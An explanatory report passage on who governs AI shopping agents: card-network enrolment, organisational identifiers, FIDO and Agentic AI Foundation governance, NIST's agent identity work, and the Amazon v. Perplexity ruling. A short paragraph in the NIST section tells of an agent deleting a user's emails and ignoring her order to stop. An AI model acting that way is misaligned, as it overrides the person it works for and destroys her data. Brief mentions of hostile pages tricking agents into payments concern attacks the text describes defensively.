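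Visa offers two ways to connect. An "Agent Provider" connects directly and runs a single branded agent. An "Agent Enabler" connects on behalf of several smaller providers and manages their onboarding. For each provider it signs up, the enabler must give Visa a legal name, public website, city, country and contact address, plus either a business tax number or an identifier from a bank that already processes the provider's card payments.

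Visa describes the guide as available to "independent developers", and a self-employed programmer with a business tax number might formally qualify. But the woman with the laptop has no business and only wants a train ticket. Block could perhaps enrol Goose as a branded agent, but that would raise the same problem as a shared Web Bot Auth key, with money at stake.

The guide lists no fee, no grounds for removing an agent and no appeal process. Operators may find these terms in their contracts with Visa, but someone deciding whether to build an agent can't compare them in advance. By contrast, a cardholder has an established way to dispute a £48 ticket.

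Mastercard is harder to assess. Its programme includes safeguards to register and verify trusted agents, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Mastercard Agent Pay*, and FF News describes an "Agent Sign-Up" tool that developers use to identify their agents. But FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public processing rules, so operators can't learn from them what would get an agent removed. Visa's rulebook is better in this respect because it has explicitly addressed agent payments since April 2026.

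Several parties then enforce the networks' decisions. Visa can withhold the payment credential, the customer's bank can decline the payment, and the shop can turn the agent away. Lohe and Allen also announced that Cloudflare would offer its customers a rule letting every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass the site's other bot protection. This is convenient for a shop that wants to block scrapers without losing sales. But it would turn the payment directories into allowlists for browsing, so an agent without a company behind it could lose access to prices as well as to the checkout.

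More simply, her own agent can find the train and fill the basket, and she can enter her card details and approve the payment herself, much as the reporter in Mumbai entered his own PIN. This is less convenient, and she would have to be awake when the cheap tickets went on sale. It also works only if the railway lets her agent browse.

### An identifier for organisations

A September 2026 proposal from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) would make the link to a registered organisation more formal. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, set up GLEIF as a non-profit in 2014. GLEIF oversees a system of 20-character codes that identify companies and other organisations in financial transactions. A verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI) is a signed credential containing an organisation's code.

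In the existing verifiable LEI system, GLEIF approves the issuers, an issuer signs the organisation's credential, and the organisation can sign credentials for people who act for it. A new paper applies this kind of identity to agents. According to *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026), the paper's argument is that agent payments depend on a layer of verifiable organisational identity. The model is meant to establish who sent an agent, what it can do and for how long.

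A code like this would distinguish companies that share a name, such as Ian Carroll's "Stripe, Inc" and the real one. It would also help a railway that wanted to bill or sue the organisation behind an agent, and it doesn't depend on one card network's directory.

The vLEI suits individuals badly because the identifier rules cover people acting in a business capacity, not someone buying her own train ticket. If shops or networks required one, she would have to form a company, find an organisation willing to answer for her agent under its own identity, or use a company's agent. Using a company's agent would be by far the easiest, so the requirement would push people from software they control towards hosted services.

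The requirement also wouldn't keep out every fraudster. Registering a company can be cheap, and a ticket tout who expects to make thousands can afford it. An organisation's identifier makes it easier to trace an honest company after a mistake, but a shell company can close before anyone collects a debt. For purchases as small as a train ticket, a prepaid sum or a low spending limit might protect the railway just as well, without any registration check.

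### The FIDO Alliance's working groups

The networks' separate schemes create extra work for anyone who builds an agent or runs a shop. On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry consortium best known for passkeys, announced that it would develop common standards. Two groups will do this work, and the announcement lists their leaders (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

| Group | Subject | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
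|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Authentication | How users delegate actions to agents | CVS Health, Google, OpenAI | Amazon, Google, Okta |
| Payments | Purchases that agents initiate | Mastercard, Visa | None named |

Google contributed AP2 as a starting text for the payments group, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. Google helped develop both texts, and Mastercard helps chair the group that will revise Verifiable Intent. Amazon, which blocks Meta's shopping agent from its own site, helps lead the work on how an agent proves that it acts for a user.

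Companies can chair a group without controlling it, and according to the announcement, members will review and develop the contributions. These companies also have relevant experience. Passkeys, which billions of people use, are good evidence that FIDO can get competitors to agree on a format. A standard for card payments developed without Visa and Mastercard would also be useless.

Membership is the bigger limit, because people outside FIDO have no way to intervene like the one critics of Web Bot Auth used at the IETF. FIDO's members carry out the work, and membership is sold in tiers, with board seats at the top. The announcement doesn't give the dues or the voting rules for the two groups. It includes statements of support from twelve board members, which are payment companies, password managers, identity and security firms, and Google. None is a consumer organisation or an open-source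 agent project.

The groups seem to be at an early stage. On 18 September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was still describing "the work ahead" in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He wants every agent to have a durable identity, limits that a person has set, and a way for that person to withdraw the agent's authority. EMVCo, which the major card networks own, maintains the specifications for chip cards and has set up its own task force on agent payments.

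Eight days before Shikiar's article, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company, announced a "Know-Your-Agent" framework. It would let card networks, digital wallets, agent platforms and online marketplaces recognise agents across payment systems. The companies are working through BuildFin.ai, a platform that Singapore's central bank convened. The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* (2026) reports that each company would keep its own approval process and risk controls.

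That would cut costs for a large agent company, which could prepare its evidence once and use it with several networks. An independent operator would gain less. She could reuse her paperwork after a refusal, but no network would have to accept an agent that another had approved. In November Mastercard and Ant announced further demonstrations of agent identity and authorisation, covering everyday purchases and business payments, in a press release carried by Thailand Business News, *Mastercard and Ant International Advance Trusted Agentic Commerce in Asia Pacific* (2026).

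### Fraud control and the fees on card payments

The networks have good reasons for wanting to know who runs an agent. A bank loses money when it accepts a fraudulent payment, which is a more serious loss than the server time a bad scraper takes from a website. Enrolment gives the networks someone to question, fine or cut off. It also makes some kinds of consumer protection possible, since American Express could hardly promise to cover purchases by any program, regardless of who wrote it.

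Shikiar points to magnetic-stripe cards, which lacked security for individual transactions. He says US card fraud had passed $16 billion by 2014, and the industry moved to chips only then. His figure looks closer to industry estimates for the whole world that year, but the comparison is still fair, because adding security after criminals have learned to exploit a system is expensive. Many customers are also wary. In a Worldpay survey that Suresh cites, 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase, but 95% had at least one concern. Worldpay sells agent detection to merchants, so it benefits from such concerns.

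The companies that control enrolment also earn money when people pay by card. In *Agentic commerce does not threaten the rails, it threatens the toll*, Kapron expects the networks to stay in the transaction but thinks agents threaten the pricing power of payment businesses, particularly the banks. Few people compare payment methods to save a shop 2%, but an agent could do it every time and ask for part of the saving. A network might reasonably see that agent as a commercial problem even if it never committed fraud.

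Visa is open about its interest in card payments. Jack Forestell, its chief product and strategy officer, said it was working "to make cards the best way to pay in the Command Line", the text window that programmers use (Visa, 2026). The same announcement introduced a partnership with OpenAI and a directory of agents and merchants that Visa has verified. But Visa's protocol lets a shop ask for forms of payment other than a network token, and Visa describes its newer connection service, Intelligent Commerce Connect, as independent of any one network (Visa, 2026).

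FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins* objects that the owners of the payment networks also decide which agents may use them, and treats this as a competition law issue. None of this is evidence that Visa or Mastercard has refused an agent for commercial reasons, but outsiders would struggle to detect such a refusal while the reasons for rejection stay private. Browser makers have similar power over certificate authorities, but they publish their policies and discuss many removals in public.

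Fraud control also tends to expand into judgements about things other than fraud. Suresh proposes scoring agents by order size, return rate and chargebacks, and writes that a trustworthy agent may still be a poor fit for a shop if its customers return too much. Shops are entitled to care about returns, but an agent that returned every faulty product for its user would get a worse score than one that didn't bother, and the score wouldn't measure whether either agent was safe.

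There is a strong case for some form of enrolment where a bank or shop has to cover the losses, but that doesn't justify letting the same company set the conditions, judge the applicants and keep its reasons private. The company could publish its grounds for refusal and accept an outside reviewer without weakening the fraud controls.

### Paying without a card

An agent can avoid the card networks by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers try to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase designed a protocol for these payments called x402, named after the web status code 402 "Payment Required", which had gone largely unused for decades.

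When the agent requests something that costs money, the site responds with that code and a price. The agent signs a stablecoin payment and sends it back, and the site delivers if the payment is valid. The agent's wallet is essentially a key pair, so the woman could create one on her laptop without a company number or anyone's approval. She would still have to get the stablecoins, usually from an exchange that checks her identity.

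Very small payments, such as a fraction of a penny per page, are an obvious use. According to Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*, Visa and the agent-payments company Skyfire both acknowledge that publishers may start charging agents small fees for access. Consumer Reports worries about whether people could still afford objective product information. An independent agent could pay those fees, but its user would be paying for pages she can now read for free.

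The main weakness of x402 payments is that they settle immediately and the payer has no right to reverse them. If the agent bought the five o'clock ticket, or a hostile page tricked it into paying a thief, the woman would have to ask the recipient for a refund. FBT Gibbons notes that many stablecoin issuers can freeze or unwind transactions, but usually do so only when a court, the police or another authority asks. The firm wrongly describes the GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law enacted in July 2025, as still awaiting enactment. The firm's main point still seems right, because the law's rules on reserves and redemption don't give a buyer the dispute rights she has with a card.

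She can limit the damage by keeping only £60 in the wallet, but the limit won't get back any money she loses. This may be a sensible trade for a fare search or a single news article, but most people would be better off paying for a holiday with the card.

Established companies are also involved in x402. Cloudflare has built it into its tools for agent developers, and Visa is working with Coinbase to make it compatible with Visa's own protocol. But the woman can only use x402 to buy her ticket if the railway accepts stablecoins.

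## The Agentic AI Foundation and NIST: from industry consortium to public standard

An agent that shops through web pages built for people has to work out what each button does. If the railway offered a direct connection for software, the woman's agent could request fares and get a plain list. The most widely used format for such connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A year later Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a consortium that the non-profit Linux Foundation launched on 9 December 2025. Two months later, a US government agency put MCP first on a list of standards it might use to identify and control agents.

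Block donated Goose to the new foundation, and OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a format for telling coding agents how to work on a particular project. AAIF (2025) named eight companies as Platinum members, the top tier: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Membership grew from 146 organisations in February 2026 to 305 in October, according to AAIF's *Agentic AI Foundation Surpasses 300 Members in Less Than One Year* (2026). By then the foundation hosted ten projects, including Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents.

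### What the foundation controls

Suppose the railway runs an MCP server. Goose connects and requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns tools such as "search fares" and "buy ticket", each with a description and the inputs it requires. The AI model uses the descriptions to choose "search fares". Goose then sends the route and date, and the server returns the fares.

To buy the ticket, Goose also needs access to the woman's account. MCP uses an older standard, OAuth, for this. She logs in on the railway's own page, so Goose never receives her password. The railway then asks her whether Goose may buy tickets for her and gives Goose a token that covers only what she agreed to.

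OAuth has usually required the software's developer to register with the railway beforehand. Nalley (2026) explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that MCP connects clients and servers that don't know each other, which removes the trust that registration provided. One proposed solution is for the software to give a web address where its developer describes it, much as Web Bot Auth uses the address of a key directory. Another is "registry-based trust", which would again rely on a list.

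The railway, not the foundation, decides whether to run an MCP server and which agents may use it. AAIF's certification tests developers' knowledge of MCP and doesn't approve agents. This is mostly good news for independent agents, since Goose can use the same format as ChatGPT without anyone's permission.

That could change if registries became the normal way to decide which software may connect, because whoever ran the main registry would be in a position like Cloudflare's. One of AAIF's working groups is studying how agents manage identities and establish trust for transactions. The Linux Foundation also hosts Agent Name Service, a separate project meant to give agents verifiable identities and help others find them.

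### Seats, fees and votes

A member's influence over the foundation depends heavily on its membership tier. The fees below, from AAIF, are for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Others pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

| Tier | Fee | Place on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat for each of eight members |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared seat, filled by election |
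| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | None listed |
| Associate | Free to approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | None, and no vote |

All eight Platinum places are taken, so a newcomer can't buy a guaranteed board seat. The foundation has no membership tier for individuals, so the woman with the laptop could suggest a change to Goose's code but couldn't join unless she formed a company. Even then, her $10,000 would not buy a board seat.

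The board sets the strategy and budget. It also appointed a Technical Committee, which defines the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. In February 2026 that committee consisted only of one representative from each Platinum member. Nalley, who works for Amazon Web Services, chairs the board, where a Shopify executive represented the Gold members.

Each project's maintainers decide what goes into it. When Anthropic donated MCP, the protocol's maintainers announced that projects would keep full autonomy over their technical direction. That limits the board's power over the protocol, but the protocol is still tied to the companies because some maintainers work for them. Nalley mentions one who is on Anthropic's technical staff.

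The arrangement is more open than the fee table suggests. Anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings, which the foundation records. Working groups accept members from every tier, and Silver members can now chair them. AAIF's *Agentic AI Foundation Announces Four New Projects* (2026) reports that four projects joined in October 2026, two of them from companies without a Platinum seat, Alibaba and Hugging Face. So the committee hasn't only admitted projects from its members' employers. The eight companies also have different interests. Cloudflare sells tools for keeping agents out, OpenAI wants its agents let in, and Amazon has some of both interests.

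Even so, Consumer Reports, the member most likely to speak for customers, can't vote on whether the foundation takes on a project. It joined as an Associate member in spring 2026, alongside two universities, two national laboratories and the US Army, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations*. It can still propose a working group on, say, price comparison. Paying members have also had trouble contributing. In *A Stronger Voice* (Pineda, 2026), the foundation concedes that the route from wanting to contribute to doing so "stayed foggy".

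### NIST starts with agents inside companies

NIST, the US standards agency, has no membership tiers and takes comments from anyone. On 5 February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and invited responses until 2 April. The paper proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. If the project went ahead, NIST would build working examples in its laboratories from commercial products and publish a practice guide.

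The paper names six standards, and most of them solve one part of the problem each:

| Standard | What it would do for agents |
|---|---|
| MCP | Connect them to tools and data |
| OAuth 2.0/2.1 | Give them limited permissions |
| OpenID Connect | Carry proof of who a user or agent is |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Give running software its own cryptographic identity |
| SCIM | Create, update and delete identities across systems |
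| NGAC | Apply detailed access rules |

Only MCP was designed for AI. The others come from years of managing staff accounts and servers, and the paper asks reviewers where they would fail. It asks, for example, how an organisation should give an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

Booth and colleagues limited the project to agents inside organisations, where there is more control over the agents and the systems they use. Their three suggested uses are office work, security analysis and software development. They state that the initial effort will not address "external agents from untrusted sources", which for the railway include a copy of Goose on a stranger's laptop. They say later rounds might cover public-facing or individual agents.

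Twelve days after the paper came out, another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute), launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) gives the initiative's three aims as supporting industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, encouraging open-source protocols, and funding or conducting research into agent security and identity.

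NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), but has been slow to turn them into guidance that organisations could follow. Two of the concept paper's authors drew on the comments in a NIST blog post, *Back to the Future*, on 27 August. The project was still listed as "planned" in the description of a talk that Galluzzo was due to give on 10 November.

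The August post warns against several shortcuts: people sharing their passwords with agents, developers leaving long-lived keys in files where others can find them, and companies asking staff to approve so many requests that they click "allow" without reading.

NIST's advice on local agents matters most for the woman with the laptop. An agent with access to a user's account can impersonate that user and do anything they can do, so NIST recommends running it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. It accepts that local agents will persist, although many people expect cloud services to be more secure. It also says consumer agents are harder to deal with than company ones, because a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. For consumer agents, it points to FIDO's work, which it describes as in its early phases.

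### What people asked NIST for

The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains OpenID Connect, sent its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) in March. The response answered a separate CAISI inquiry into agent security, but it addresses many of the same issues as the concept paper.

The foundation mainly asked that agents have their own identities instead of borrowing people's credentials. Members had seen private equity firms let AI assistants log in as partners to study possible takeovers, and insurers let agents log in as human staff to decide claims. If such an agent makes a bad decision, the records attribute it to the person. The foundation also wanted tokens to expire within minutes, after finding some that lasted four months. It urged NIST to recommend that AI companies offer alternatives to API keys, the fixed passwords that programs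 use, and named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that still required them.

The OpenID Foundation also asks NIST to recognise the need for a shared framework for deciding which issuers to trust. It criticises ad hoc allowlists and hand-registered keys, and offers its own standard, OpenID Federation, as an example of such a framework. A website would trace an organisation's signed details back to a "trust anchor" it accepts, much as a browser traces a certificate back to a root. Software could make this check, which would replace thousands of private lists. Someone would still have to choose the anchors, as browser makers do for certificates, and the foundation expects smaller organisations and ordinary users to adopt anchors that others run.

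*Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* (Astral, 2026) argues for identities that don't depend on any organisation. Astral is an AI agent that a person known as JJ operates on the network behind the social media service Bluesky, and it wrote the comment with help from people who build such agents. The comment asks NIST to add decentralised identifiers, a W3C standard in which the holder proves control of an identifier with a cryptographic key. On Bluesky's network, an agent can keep its identifier when it moves to another hosting company.

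Astral also asks NIST to reconsider leaving out agents from outside organisations, saying they are already common on open networks and outnumber company agents in publicly observable interactions. That comparison proves little, because companies' agents mostly work where the public can't observe them, and Astral counts only about 40 agents on its own network. The better argument is that outside agents raise problems that a company's identity system doesn't solve, so experience with internal agents may not apply to them.

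Its most useful example is an accident in February 2026, when an agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Meta's director of AI alignment, who had told it to confirm before acting. The agent lost that instruction when it compressed its memory, and it didn't stop when she ordered it to, so she had to disconnect the machine. Astral concludes that a limit should be set in the permissions, where the agent can't lose it. A token that allowed reading but not deleting would have saved the emails, regardless of who had issued the agent's identity.

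Other responses asked for similar safeguards. The identity company SpruceID wanted limits that would hold even after an attacker took over an agent's reasoning. According to Kotz's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, two industry coalitions wanted durable logs and a clear record of what a person intended and what the agent did.

In a comment under the August post, a representative of Atsign, which describes itself as an open-source project, explained a design in which each agent makes its own key on the machine it runs on. The representative also asked to take part. Galluzzo says the 600 responses came from "across industry" but doesn't say how many came from consumer groups or people who run agents at home.

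Comparing the requests with the August post gives a mixed result:

| Request | Made by | NIST's August post |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | OpenID Foundation | Agrees |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | OpenID Foundation | Agrees, but sets no maximum lifetime |
| Alternatives to API keys | OpenID Foundation | Warns about the keys, but doesn't call on AI companies to replace them |
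| A shared framework for trusting issuers | OpenID Foundation | Not mentioned |
| Limits that don't rely on written instructions | Astral | Partly agrees, recommending narrow permissions and sandboxes |
| Decentralised identifiers | Astral | Not mentioned |
| Work on agents from outside organisations | Astral | Discusses consumer agents, but makes no commitment |
| Rules for agents' stored memories | Astral | Not mentioned |

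The overlap with the OpenID Foundation is considerable, but it doesn't show that the foundation persuaded NIST. The February paper already proposed OAuth and separate agent identities, and security specialists have warned for decades against sharing passwords. The August post credits the public comments as a whole rather than any particular sender. The most successful requests matched what NIST already planned to do. A blog post is a poor guide to what NIST will eventually publish, so the missing items may still appear.

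### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

NIST can't fine a company for ignoring its advice. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a panel at which CAISI's acting director used brake lights to explain this approach. He said they are red everywhere because the industry agreed on the colour with NIST's help, without a government mandate.

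Brake lights show how a voluntary standard can become law. US federal safety rules have required red brake lights since the late 1960s, and those rules drew heavily on standards that the car industry's engineers had already written.

Government purchasing can do the same. In 2015 NIST published SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for sensitive but unclassified information. The Defense Department then wrote the requirements into its contracts and gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to comply. A small engineering firm that chose not to meet them had to give up the work.

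A regulator may also copy a standard into its own rules. When the US Drug Enforcement Administration allowed electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs in 2010, it required doctors to pass identity checks that met a NIST guideline, citing a 2008 draft. This made NIST's technical advice a condition of prescribing those drugs electronically.

Private contracts can make a standard binding without a regulator. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies set up a council in 2006 to manage security rules for card data. Shops follow these rules because their contracts with their banks require it. Insurers can apply similar pressure. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber insurance policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. The customer agreed to the cancellation.

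None of this has happened yet with NIST's agent project, which has produced no guide to cite. But the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommend a distinct identity and narrow permissions for every agent, as Enterprise Security Tech reports. Once several agencies recommend the same thing, a bank or insurer can easily treat it as the minimum.

The limited scope of NIST's project could then matter a great deal. Suppose the practice guide tells a bank to give every agent an identity in a central company register, which is sensible advice for the bank's own agents. If a regulator or insurer later asks whether "all agents" that reach the bank's systems meet the guide, the bank's simplest way to say yes is to turn away customers' agents, including the one on the laptop. Nobody at NIST would have decided to exclude her, and although she could comment on NIST's next draft or challenge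 a regulator's rule in court, neither would help much if the bank had made the decision itself.

### Is this regulatory capture?

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms may each gain millions from a rule, so they can afford to lobby for it, while the cost to each member of the public is too small to justify opposing it. Stigler expected firms to seek, among other things, control over the entry of new competitors.

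He tested this on American states' truck weight limits from the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where farmers, who wanted heavier trucks, had more trucks, and lower limits where trucks competed more directly with railways. This pattern fits his theory, but it doesn't show how any particular rule came about.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain that people allege capture far too readily. They say an accuser should define the public interest in a form others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good but less than it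 should.

People can disagree about what the public interest is. If it means letting people use agents of their choice while websites can still stop fraud and overload, NIST has neglected independent agents. But starting with company agents is probably right if the aim is for organisations to quickly stop giving software their employees' passwords, since employers can act on the advice at once.

A shift is harder to find. NIST left outside agents out of its first paper and still excluded them from the planned project in November, so the industry had no earlier, broader plan to narrow. The change from AI Safety Institute to CAISI is a better candidate. Digital Watch describes it as a move from a purely safety-focused approach towards standards and innovation, with security still a priority. Nobody can know whether that was a move away from the public interest, because it depends on what the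 institute would otherwise have done about agents.

There is plenty of industry activity, but that doesn't show that industry caused a shift. At the panel, CAISI's acting director and a White House adviser appeared with representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have Platinum seats at AAIF, as does Google DeepMind's parent company. Anthropic's representative praised the Commerce Secretary, who oversees NIST. MCP went from Anthropic to AAIF to NIST's list in about two months. These facts could suggest capture, but MCP was already in wide use, and a paper on connecting agents to tools would have looked strange without it.

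The government also had its own reasons for favouring American companies' standards. *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), from the Washington policy institute FDD, presents the initiative as part of an effort to secure American technological dominance. If that is right, officials may have wanted an industry-led process even if no company had lobbied for one. To an independent developer, the result could look the same as capture, but Carpenter and Moss would not call it that.

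Some evidence suggests that the agency has not been captured. The August post criticises early users of agents for putting features ahead of security. It also warns against API keys, which the biggest AI companies still relied on in March, according to the OpenID Foundation. A captured agency would have had little reason to publish either criticism, although neither harms the companies much while the advice remains voluntary.

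This record does not support the charge of capture. Proving it would require evidence such as a NIST guide that uses a company's proposed wording, where the wording disadvantages independent agents and NIST ignored objections to it. All comments on the concept paper are subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, so a researcher could compare them with the draft guide once NIST publishes one.

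Less deliberate influence would be harder to detect. In the same book, James Kwak describes cultural capture, in which regulators come to share an industry's view of a problem through regular contact, without bribes or threats. If nearly everyone NIST hears from manages agents for large organisations, its staff may sincerely conclude that those are the agents that matter. The concept paper's scope is equally consistent with this explanation and with ordinary caution about a hard problem.

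### Expertise and who gets a vote

The best defence of industry's role is that outsiders would write worse standards. The OAuth problem Nalley describes only became obvious once people were connecting agents to servers that had never registered them. NIST's staff could have found it eventually, but MCP's maintainers were already dealing with it. As with card payments, a standard the main companies refused to adopt would also be useless.

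Collaboration has also produced features that customers can use. In January 2026 MCP's maintainers released MCP Apps, which lets a tool show a form or chart inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together from earlier work, and ChatGPT, Claude and Goose adopted it. At the February panel, Anthropic's representative said that before MCP, a business that connected its systems to one company's model had to rewrite everything to change supplier. He had an interest in saying so, but an open format does make switching easier, and it helps small developers more than a set of private formats would.

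This is a good argument for involving the companies, but it doesn't explain why eight of them need guaranteed seats while Consumer Reports has no vote. Someone can know how to build an agent without knowing how a refused customer finds out what went wrong, or whether a blind user's software still works after a site changes its rules. Universities also have technical expertise, but AAIF gives them no vote either.

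American insurance regulators have dealt with a similar imbalance. In another chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Daniel Schwarcz discusses programmes that support consumer representatives. The national association of state insurance regulators pays for some of these representatives to attend its meetings, where company lawyers would otherwise do most of the talking. AAIF collects $2.8 million from its Platinum members at the listed rate. For a small fraction of that, it could pay a few independent developers to attend its identity working group, and it could also give them a vote.

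## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether the user or the website authorises an agent

Better standards would help a shop recognise an agent, but they don't settle whether a customer may use an agent the shop doesn't want. Amazon and Perplexity have been in court over this since November 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Perplexity says the user's permission is enough, and Amazon says the assistant needs Amazon's permission too.

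### How the dispute began

Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, traces the dispute to November 2024. Perplexity was then buying goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts it managed, which made returns difficult. Kaba says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached an agreement.

Amazon noticed Comet's assistant in its store in early August 2025, when Comet was presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Kaba writes that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version that bypassed the block. His letter of 31 October gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply, and Amazon sued on 4 November.

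For decades, browsers have used each other's names in the user-agent string, the line that names a visiting program, so that sites don't turn them away. Chrome's own string includes "Mozilla" and "Safari". This custom, and the open-source code Comet shares with Chrome, make it less damning that Comet called itself Chrome. But the custom doesn't explain why Perplexity released a new version within a day of Amazon's block, if Kaba's account is right.

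### Screenshots and instructions

Suppose the woman with the laptop installs Comet and asks the assistant to buy a phone charger from Amazon. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the appeals court understood the system:

1. Comet, running on her laptop, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from her laptop to Perplexity's servers.
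3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular charger.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in her browser, which sends the next request to Amazon.

On this description, Amazon's servers receive requests only from her laptop, although Perplexity's servers help choose what the laptop requests. Perplexity based its defence on where the requests come from, and Amazon based its case on Perplexity's role in choosing them.

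### The injunction

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information, and that this caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

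Perplexity's users had given their permission, so Amazon relied on a 2016 decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures logged in to Facebook with passwords its users had given it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could revoke the company's access despite the users' permission, and that the company violated the CFAA by continuing after it received a cease-and-desist letter. No court had yet applied this rule to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

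On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney called the question close but granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep the assistant out while the case continued. She held that customers could not override Amazon's refusal by letting the assistant into their accounts, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The order was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

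### Who "accesses" Amazon

A three-judge panel vacated the injunction on 4 August, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. The panel concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't "accessed" Amazon's computers at all. That made authorisation irrelevant, so the panel didn't decide whether the user's permission outranks the website's.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court defined access as entering a computer system or a part of one. The panel ruled out direct entry by Perplexity because Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. It then considered whether Perplexity entered by using the assistant as a tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company, and the panel called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In its view, the user enters Amazon's site with the assistant's help, and Perplexity doesn't enter merely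 by receiving screenshots and returning instructions.

The first step is convincing if the technical description is accurate, but the second is more debatable. A burglar who steers a robot through someone's window has arguably entered the house. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were similarly active when they directed the assistant through a customer's account. One difference is that the customer owns the account, chooses the task and runs the browser.

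The CFAA is a criminal law, and under the rule of lenity courts read ambiguous criminal laws against liability, so the panel also had a reason to resolve doubts in Perplexity's favour. If Perplexity were accessing Amazon illegally, its users might be criminals for helping, and the panel thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with a browser. *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that a judge at the June hearing had already raised the "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old law to the assistant.

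Earlier cases allowed for this result. In *Power Ventures*, the court assumed that the company had accessed Facebook and mostly discussed authorisation. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial court found that a browser extension did not access Facebook when it collected data that Facebook had already sent to users. The panel acknowledged that Comet's assistant does more than collect data, but Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) identifies the lack of direct contact between Perplexity's servers and Amazon's as the decisive fact.

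The ruling on California's law looks less secure. That law also covers "causing to be accessed", and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. An instruction to click "buy" arguably causes input to Amazon's servers. The panel accepted that the state definition might be broader, but said the focus was still on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and again identified that person as the user.

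### Harm and the public interest

A preliminary injunction also requires evidence of harm that money can't repair. The panel found Amazon's evidence weak, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026). Amazon said the assistant spoiled the shopping experience, but the panel thought this harm was more abstract than the goodwill a shop loses when it sends the wrong product. The panel also expected users to blame the assistant they had chosen. That may be optimistic, since someone who receives the wrong product will probably complain to Amazon first. Amazon also offered only limited evidence of a security risk.

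The panel then weighed the hardship to each company and the public interest. Because Amazon would probably lose its hacking claims, it had little basis for stopping Perplexity's business in the meantime. The panel wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

### What the ruling left open

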